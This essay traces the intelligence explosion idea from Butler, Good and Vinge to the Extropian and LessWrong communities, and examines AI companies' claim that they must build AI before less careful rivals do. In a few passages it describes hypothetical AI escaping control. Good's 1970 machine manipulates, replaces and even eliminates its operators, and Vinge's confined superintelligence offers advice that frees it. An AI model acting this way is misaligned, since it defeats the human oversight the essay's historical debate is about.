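# The intelligence explosion idea: its history and its use in AI companies' accounts of themselves

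## What the intelligence explosion idea says and how companies use it

An intelligence explosion is a runaway growth in machine intelligence that would begin once machines became good enough to design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades afterwards people discussed it mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops rather than in universities, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted with regret in *The Singularity* (2010). People in a position to bring it about now discuss it too. In September 2026 the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio put their names to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. The paper uses the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less, according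 to the summary from GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. It asks heads of government to prepare for such an explosion. AI companies also cite the prospect as a reason for building the technology themselves.

### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines. With one missing step filled in, the reasoning runs:

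1. An "ultraintelligent machine" is a machine that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in turn, and their successors better still.

Good stated the first three steps and concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that he only implied the repetition in the last step, though the argument depends on it.

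Chalmers turned this into an argument whose premises a critic can deny one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive, that it will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. AI may take centuries, he says, and each later step may take decades. Every step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. So even if the argument is sound, it does not show that superintelligence will arrive whatever people do.

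### What the argument assumes without saying so

If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and after 49 generations the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. This is the sort of multiple Chalmers has in mind for superintelligence. In his example of diminishing returns, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, so all four steps above hold, but the total gain never passes about 21%.

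Good's reasoning therefore also requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Chalmers's version of this assumption, the proportionality thesis, holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

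Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is weak. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) objects that this example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The example also treats intelligence as a talent for design, which many of Turing's clever contemporaries lacked. Thorstad expects the thesis to fail over a long series of improvements because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad argues that the remaining problems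 are harder, and a more intelligent researcher would face the same ones.

The drug figures are good evidence that research gets harder, but weaker evidence against an explosion, because the supply of AI researchers could perhaps grow a thousandfold in a few years, which the supply of human researchers cannot. Chan and colleagues rest much of their case on this. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. On evidence they call preliminary, they judge that the feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Good imagined a more intelligent designer, while the 2026 version of the idea relies at least as much on having more designers. Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had discussed such a "population explosion" in 1985.

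Adding more workers, even a very large number, may not speed up every part of a process. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth stays at the same speed, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this on a small scale. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of automating its own research, reports that Claude models write most of the company's new code and that human review of the code has become a bottleneck.

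An intelligence explosion also requires each generation of machines to follow quickly from the last. Forty-nine generations would take 245 years at five years each, which few people would call an explosion, but only about four years at a month each. To explain how generations could be that short, Chalmers supposes that machines more intelligent than people would also run on much faster hardware. He distinguishes this from what he calls a speed explosion, in which AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physics would cut the series short. Machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse, so an argument that one will happen does not show that the other will.

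Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow. Chalmers replies that the argument also works with another ability, such as programming, if it helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. This reply matters more now than it did in 2010. People would care about such an explosion only so far as other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers finds that easier to believe of science than of happiness.

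### Four terms that people run together

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has the full range of human cognitive abilities. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans in nearly every field, but writers disagree about how far. Chalmers requires a gap as large as the one between a human and a mouse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used a much weaker definition when he said that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives his definition as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions. A forecast of that kind could come true without an intelligence explosion.

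An intelligence explosion is one possible route to superintelligence, but decades of ordinary human research might also get there. An explosion might not follow the arrival of AGI if returns to research fell fast enough, or it might start before AGI. Chalmers points out that a machine well below human level overall could set it off, provided it could improve itself or design better systems. The companies' current work is closer to the case where an explosion starts before AGI, since they are automating AI research while their systems still do other things badly. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% early in the year.

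Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop behind an explosion, in which a system improves itself or builds its successor, which then does the same. The loop can work without causing an explosion, as in the example of halving gains, where the machines stall at 21%. Anthropic uses the phrase only for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

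"Singularity" is the loosest of these words. The mathematician John von Neumann used it in conversation, by 1958 at the latest, for a point at which accelerating technology would end human affairs as people knew them. In a 1993 essay that The Decoder has reprinted, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, and called superhuman intellect "the essence of the Singularity". Chalmers found three senses of the word: rapid change with unpredictable results, a literal run to infinity, and Good's recursive process, which is the sense he adopted. By then many people treated the singularity and the intelligence explosion as the same thing. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues present the singularity as a later name for what Good described.

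This confusion makes it unclear what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant when he said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted the remark and reported that the industry had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement. Altman was claiming that an intelligence explosion had begun if he meant Good's process, but his claim is much easier to defend if he meant only fast and bewildering change. According to the ABC7 News article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, he also recalled that he and others used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

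### The companies and the guardian claim

OpenAI, which Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair in August 2026.

The guardian claim is a company's claim that it should build advanced AI because the technology is coming anyway and others would build it less safely. Anthropic makes this claim in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which sets out the character the company wants its models to have. Anthropic calls building a technology it considers potentially dangerous "a calculated bet" and argues that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument for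 an intelligence explosion does not show that powerful AI is coming regardless, since deliberate prevention is one of Chalmers's defeaters.

### Two ways of reading a text

Intellectual historians study what an author was doing by writing a text in its setting, and how a phrase changes meaning as it passes from one group to another. Good's paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, and four of the six sentences in its abstract concern the workings of the human brain, so Good was proposing a way to build the machine as well as predicting what it would do. His best-known sentence calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation leaves out this condition, so a reader who sees only that version gets the prediction without its safety clause. The same words can also serve different purposes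 in different settings. OpenAI's mission statement addresses customers and recruits when it appears on a web page, but it has legal weight in the tax returns from which Willison (2026) collected it for *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether the non-profit deserves its exemption.

Discourse analysis examines the effects of a text's wording. In the clause "if powerful AI is coming regardless", AI is the grammatical subject, and the companies that pay for and train the models are not mentioned. This makes the technology's arrival look more like a natural event than a decision. The wording has this effect whether or not anyone intended it, so finding it in a text is little evidence of the writer's motives.

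### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about AI companies often shift between three questions without saying so: whether the intelligence explosion idea is true, whether the people who use it believe it, and whose interests it serves.

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that recursive self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, and argued that the world should have the option of pausing. Fortune (2026) observed that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. The warning may also advertise the company's product, but it could still be correct and sincere.

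Sincere belief in the idea does not show that it is true. People who expect an intelligence explosion have more reason than others to join a company that might produce one, so the staff would believe in it strongly whether or not it is true. Anthropic came close to conceding this in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it said its picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong and added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

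The idea can serve several interests at once. Axios reports that a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Chan and colleagues use the same idea to argue for auditors inside AI companies and a limit on how fast capabilities grow, measures that would restrain the employers of some of the paper's authors.

Mathematical models, measurements of AI systems and philosophical arguments help assess whether the idea is true. Emails, court exhibits, interviews and surveys help establish whether people believe it, and private records are most useful when the writer did not expect outsiders to read them. Company publications, investor documents and discourse analyses mainly help show whom the idea serves. A public statement is weak evidence of belief because it is written to persuade. Early printed texts and forum archives show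 what people meant by the idea, and what some of them believed before there was much money in it.

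## Printed texts from 1863 to 1993

Good named the intelligence explosion, but most of the ideas behind it were in print before 1965, several of them first in fiction. The oldest is the fear that machines will replace people. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* describes the letter as perhaps the first published argument for stopping technological progress to keep machines from dominating humanity.

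Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and that over the ages humans would become the inferior race. He called on people to destroy every machine. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser included these passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his 2012 timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI. Butler's letter does not describe an intelligence explosion, because people design the machines and improve them at a human pace, and so could also stop.

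### Machines that design machines

Science-fiction writers supplied the missing step. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", published in *Weird Tales* in 1929, machines learn to reproduce and to design their own offspring, and the human race dies out. John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) comes closer to the modern idea. Humans and machines live together peacefully until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a super-intelligent machine to fight them off, which leads to successively better machines. The last of these defeats the invaders but is then the only surviving species on Earth. One of the last two humans takes comfort that machine evolution does not need thousands of years for each advance and "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such stories, also describes Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), in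 which a human-like race instructs a thinking machine to make better versions of itself.

Muehlhauser's timeline lists Campbell only as further reading under Butler, and dates the precursor of the intelligence explosion to von Neumann in 1948. Campbell's plot had the feedback loop and the speed sixteen years earlier. His machines build a superintelligence to meet a worse danger from outside, a motive that later authors took up in earnest. In 1965, Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point about an explosion outside science fiction.

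Von Neumann came to the subject through a puzzle about automata, machines that carry out a procedure by themselves. If a machine can only build machines simpler than itself, a line of machines building machines must eventually end. In 1948 he argued that this limit holds only below a certain level of complication, and that automata above it can reproduce "or even construct higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he called this level a "critical size" and said that above it the building of automata by automata could become "explosive" if someone arranged it properly.

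Von Neumann claimed that a machine below the critical size can build only machines less complex than itself, while a machine above it may be able to build a more complex one. He did not say how much more complex, so the complexity of successive machines could still level off, as in Chalmers's example of halving gains. He gave no timescale in these passages, and he was writing about complexity rather than intelligence. "Critical size" and "explosive" are also terms from nuclear weapons, which von Neumann had helped to design, and they suggest a speed that his argument does not establish.

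Turing reached a more alarming conclusion from a different starting point, the ability of machines to learn. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control. Like Butler's, his prediction that people would lose control did not depend on machines designing other machines.

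### Good's papers before 1965

Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, where the two men talked about intelligent machines. Barrat tells this story in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. Good first hinted at an explosion in print in one sentence of a book review, *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951). He wrote that a machine that could do its own programming would probably go from being intellectually inferior to a human to being superior. That threshold now looks too low, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code but cannot yet develop a successor by itself.

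The word "explosion" appeared eight years later. Good gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958 on perceptrons, early artificial neural networks, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Nearly all of it is about nerve cells and pattern recognition, but on the last page Good supposed that a good enough machine might cost $100 million. He wrote that its owners could use it to design a better one, that an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

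Good then made an argument about timing that later readers have mostly overlooked. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so the world would move very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that programming ordinary computers to imitate intelligence was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Contrary to his first premise, weak AI systems turned out to be useful. Although Good opens his best-known paper with a plea for speed, his conclusion here is an early case for slowing takeoff.

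Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the route in more detail. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Isaac Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other pressing fields would then make "giant strides every month". In a note he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a loose standard that a very good decade of research might meet.

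His plan for control was that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, though he gave no reason why they would. He called this a possible route to world government.

The same essay contains some of the earliest objections to the idea. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion would be specially bred human geniuses, though he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. An editor added a paragraph directly under Good's text, saying that some scientific problems might be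 so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make headway. Thorstad made a similar argument sixty years later. When a reader complained in 2012 that Muehlhauser's timeline left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for any criticism of a rapid takeoff from before 1993. The editor's paragraph is a fair candidate.

### The 1965 paper read whole

Good's famous argument takes up one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long. The paper opens with a different claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never argued for this directly. He came closest when he wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the social problems it created as well as those due to "microbes and men". Barrat thinks Good meant the nuclear arms race, pollution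 and war, and suggests that Good, having seen computing machines help to defeat Germany, would naturally expect better ones to save the world again. This is plausible, but Good does not give his reasons in the paper.

Good said that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, not that people must learn how before they build it. This condition is strange because people would depend on the machine's advice about control when they had the least reason to trust it. In 1959 he had wanted designers to give machines the right aim from the start, which is a safer plan if anyone knows how to do it.

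In a third passage, Good estimated the machine's value in money. An economist had put the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million. On those figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be enough to cover the cost. But he had also written that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant, so the machine's value could be negative. If the potential harm were as great as the potential benefit, the machine would be worth building only if benefit were more likely than harm, however little it cost.

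The usual version of the argument starts from a machine already far better than any human. Good also addressed the step from human-level intelligence to that point. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no evidence for this. The argument needs this step or something like it, because a machine that only equals one human researcher contributes no more than another researcher would.

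Another objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could improve itself instead by adding new equipment, so he had both forms of recursive self-improvement in mind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, to be good at language, and to learn partly through reward and punishment. This describes today's leading AI systems very well, but his dates were much less accurate. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between 13 and 30 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century.

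Most readers know only the famous paragraph, often without the condition that ends it. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the paragraph but stops at the last invention "that man need ever make". MIRI's founders created it because they feared superintelligent machines, so the omission is unlikely to reflect indifference to danger. Chalmers also left out the condition, as Good himself had done in the conclusions of the 1965 paper, where he restated the claim that the machine would be the last invention people need make.

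Besides the condition, the short quotation leaves out Good's reason for wanting the machine. The paragraph alone is a prediction about what machines will do. In the whole paper, Good argues for building one soon for the sake of human survival, although he did not know how to control it and was unsure whether its value would be positive.

The idea that people must build superintelligence to be safe was therefore in print by 1965, fifty years before OpenAI was founded. This was not yet the guardian claim, because Good did not argue that the machine was coming regardless, or that he should build it before someone less careful did. His idea for control in 1962 was a single machine under the United Nations, so there would be no race between a careful company and a careless one.

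### Good's later doubts

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good called for an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued that even if the chance of getting one soon was small, its effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

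He also explained why the obvious safeguard, an operator who can switch the machine off, might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. A sensible organisation might accept all but the last few steps as ordinary advice. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

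In 1982 Good returned to his 1965 hope that the machine would help solve the problem it posed. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so designers might not be able to work out an adequate ethics for a machine in advance. He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it about ethics. This has the same weakness as asking the machine how to control it. A machine with bad values could give a persuasive but wrong answer, and people who had not solved the problem themselves would have trouble spotting the error.

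Leslie Pendleton, Good's secretary and friend, told Barrat that Good eventually changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a biographical note from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Cade put the argument from competition in print in 1966, a year after Good's paper. He expected political leaders to realise slowly that someone could build machines with superhuman thinking ability. He thought a nation led by such a machine would quickly dominate the world, so sooner or later someone would try to build one, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere", where people were more used to dictatorship. Other nations would have to hand control to their own machines or submit, and Cade thought the process would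 end in a single dictatorship over the whole Earth. He accepted both premises of the guardian claim but did not find them reassuring. If the builder has to surrender control to the machine to keep up, it matters much less who the builder is.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke took Good's argument to a mass audience in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in 1968. Clarke described a "chain reaction" in which computer generations might last only a few months and end in a "mental explosion". He repeated Good's claims about survival and the last invention, but left out his condition that the machine be docile. Good had written that building the machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke also warned of the danger, replying that this time people might be the other animals.

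Clarke also quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT, who had written in 1966 that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become "nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". Minsky's point does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because there is no reason for even a slowly improving technology to stop at the human level. He left open whether people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke found ominous.

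In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz echoed Good's opening sentence more cautiously. He wrote that the survival of man "may depend" on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. He doubted that a merely intelligent person could predict which would happen.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, gave the fullest case for haste in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued for rushing towards them because the universe keeps producing disasters. A deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit, or the sun will expand, and a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture copes better with all of these. Because larger disasters are also rarer, he concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

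The mathematics behind that phrase is sound. If a culture faces a 1% risk of destruction every century, its chance of lasting forever is zero, because 0.99 multiplied by itself repeatedly approaches zero. If growth halves the risk each century, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, the chance of lasting forever is about 98%.

This supports growth in the long run, but it is a poor argument for hurrying. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in a hundred million years, so waiting a century to build the machines more safely would add about a one-in-a-million risk of such an impact. A new virus is a better reason to hurry. Moravec would also have to weigh these dangers against the one he admits the machines bring, which he does not do in this passage. The survivor in his argument is "a culture", which might consist entirely of machines, and Campbell's last humans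 consoled themselves with the same idea.

### Vinge's horizon

Vernor Vinge's main point about the intelligence explosion was that it would put an end to useful prediction, whereas Good had described the process and tried to say what it would bring. In a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge compared the coming of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, with the world beyond it past human understanding. His 1993 essay made "singularity" the usual word for this.

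Taken strictly, such a horizon would hide good outcomes as well as bad ones, so no one could know that a careful developer's superintelligence would turn out better than a careless one's. Vinge did not take it that strictly, since he was confident that confining a superintelligence would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge wrote that over years of its own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

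Good's machine of 1970 escapes in much the same way, by giving its operators good advice, but it does not need the extra speed. If Vinge is right, the docility condition of 1965 is hard to rely on, because it requires people to take advice about control from the machine they are trying to control. Vinge's argument has a weakness, since masters who know about the danger could refuse all advice, but the machine would then be of little use, and its owners would have a strong reason to relax the rule.

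Vinge also thought that bans would fail. He argued that the advantages of automation were so great that a country which forbade it would only ensure that someone else got it first. By 1993, before any of today's leading AI companies existed, Good's appeal to survival, Moravec's appeal to other dangers and the argument that a rival would get there first were all in print.

### How the authors differ

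| Author | What drives the growth | How fast | Who is in control | Hasten or prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | People improve machines | Over ages | Machines, eventually | Prevent |
| Campbell, 1932 | Machines design better machines | Overnight leaps | Machines | Takes no side |
| Von Neumann, 1948–49 | Automata build more complex automata | No timescale | No view | No view |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines learn | Not long | Machines | No view |
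| Good, 1959–65 | Machines design better machines | A very short transition | People, if the machine is docile | Start early, lengthen the transition |
| Minsky, 1966 | Machines keep improving | Unknown | Possibly people | No view |
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Follows Good | No timescale | Possibly machines | Perhaps hasten |
| Moravec, 1988 | Competition favours clever machines | No timescale | Machines may displace people | Hasten |
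| Vinge, 1993 | Minds better than ours build still better ones | Too fast to foresee | Nobody can confine it | Prevention would fail |

None of these writers derived the speed of the growth. They described it with words such as "overnight" or "explosive", or assumed that computer generations would be short. Ray Solomonoff put the growth into equations only in 1985.

Of the nine writers, only Butler wanted to prevent the machines altogether, although others doubted that people could control them. Turing expected the machines to take over, and Vinge thought nobody could confine them. The later writers who gave a reason for continuing cited the benefits, rivals or other dangers. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, which the argument for an intelligence explosion does not provide.

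### What the texts cannot show

Publication dates show who printed an idea first, but they are poor evidence of who learned it from whom. When Good introduced the intelligence explosion in 1965, he gave three references for it, all to his own work. Turing's radio talk and Good's review both date from 1951, after years of unrecorded conversation between the two men. Either could have had the idea first, or they could have worked it out together. The novelist E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his story of a world run by a machine, which is better evidence of influence than any similarity between two texts.

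An author's reasons for writing a paper are also hard to infer from its text. Good told an interviewer in 1996 that his study of artificial neural networks had led him to write the 1965 essay. That reason fits the essay's contents much better than its dramatic first sentence does.

The selection of texts can also make a few scattered remarks over 130 years look like a tradition. *AI Risk & Opportunity* collects new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe and leaves out work that dealt only with whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. Most of the scientists who read Good and were unimpressed would have had no reason to publish anything.

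The texts also contain no record of what their readers did. An IBM research report had a small audience and *Playboy* a very large one, but neither left a record of anyone changing a research plan because of it. A better record begins with the Extropians mailing list of 1991, where readers of these authors replied to one another in writing.

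## Mailing lists, blogs and forums since 1991

In the 1990s, readers of Vinge and Moravec began arguing about the intelligence explosion on mailing lists, and later on blogs and forums. Many of them at first wanted to speed up the development of superintelligent AI but later came to fear it. Some of the people who went on to found or fund AI companies came across the idea in these discussions.

| Community | Prominent members | What survives | What its members added |
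|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list, from 1991 | Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Minsky | Posts from 1996 onwards | Demands for reasons why growth would be fast |
| SL4 list, from 2000 | Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hibbard | Posts, with copies on members' own sites | The view that everything depends on the machine's goals |
| Overcoming Bias, from 2006 | Hanson, Yudkowsky | Posts, comments and a book of the 2008 debate | A dispute over whether one project could outrun the world |
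| LessWrong, from 2009 | Yudkowsky, Alexander, Christiano | Posts, comments and votes, with later edits to some texts | A wide readership and a shared vocabulary |
| Effective Altruism Forum (2014) and Alignment Forum (2018) | Grant-makers, researchers, company staff | Posts, comments and votes | Money, careers and technical proposals |

### The Extropians

The Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who trusted technology far more than they trusted governments. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, they still influence much of online intellectual culture, especially among effective altruists and rationalists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists gathered around LessWrong to study how to reason better. Two graduate students with no money started the Extropy Institute, which ran the Extropians' mailing list. One of them recalled in the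 newsletter Roots of Progress that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

The archive holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, in which a programmer describes a search tool he or she recently built for it. The authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks. The public messages start in 1996, when the list was already five years old, so they cannot show who first raised the intelligence explosion there.

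In September 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist on the list, invited people to discuss why anyone expected the change to be so fast. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists those he invited, including Good, Minsky, Moravec, Bostrom and the young Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge had linked the speed of progress to the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Hanson objected that growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that the growth rate had hardly changed in the decades when computers became vastly faster.

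Vinge replied that a "very hard takeoff" seemed most likely to him, though he said it would be foolish to bet on it. He ranked no singularity at all as the second most likely outcome, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how fast the takeoff would be.

Yudkowsky, then eighteen and a self-taught writer on AI, had no such doubts. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he asked the list whether it would be so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". He was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but he no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would be much the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%. The post is good evidence that some people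 sincerely held this opinion, because nobody could have made money from it in 1998.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a new, restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He barred discussion of ethics and of whether a future was desirable in principle. Because the movement had many intelligent people but very little money, he expected to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

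### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2013. Much of its early discussion took place on the mailing list SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level 4", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly.

Yudkowsky later wrote in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that his plan between 1996 and 2000 was to get any superintelligence as fast as possible, by whatever method looked promising. Yudkowsky (2000) told fellow enthusiasts in *The Singularitarian Principles* that "your success counts as my success", and that someone who would count another person's singularity as a failure had no place among them. This makes sense if every superintelligence will turn out well, because then it does not matter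 who builds it. The guardian claim rests on the opposite assumption, that the outcome depends on how careful the builder is. Yudkowsky came to accept that assumption in two steps.

The first was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long design for a machine with benevolent goals. At the time he regarded it as a contingency plan, in case he was wrong about superintelligences being good by nature, and he kept arguing for speed. In April 2001 Eugene Leitl, another Extropian, compared AI projects to letting children play football on a minefield and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*. He supposed that going ahead carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, while trying to stop had a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of raising it to 60%, because "rogue factions" would then build the technology in secret.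 On those figures, stopping carried an overall risk of 59.4%, which made it a much worse choice.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the 1%. With his other figures unchanged, stopping is the better choice if its chance of working is above two in three. Leitl had also asked for a delay, which is easier to achieve than a permanent ban. Yudkowsky had set out most of the guardian claim here, fourteen years before OpenAI was founded.

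The second step undid much of this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates it to late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 designs and understood what they would have done. He decided he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet." He also stopped measuring himself against rivals, because even the best project, he wrote, could still kill everyone.

Shane Legg, who would co-found DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments under that post. He thought that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably not get there first, and its work would then be unlikely to affect the future. Vladimir Nesov, another reader, answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Carl Shulman wrote that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival could be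 right, but that the argument "goes wrong when it is used in a biased fashion". Yudkowsky replied that other AI researchers wanted to press on without understanding even the basic problems he had already found, and excused themselves by saying that someone else would get there first.

Legg and Nesov could both have been right. A safe design may be useless if another is built first, and that first design may be fatal if it is unsafe. If both are true, a careful developer's only good option is to slow everyone down.

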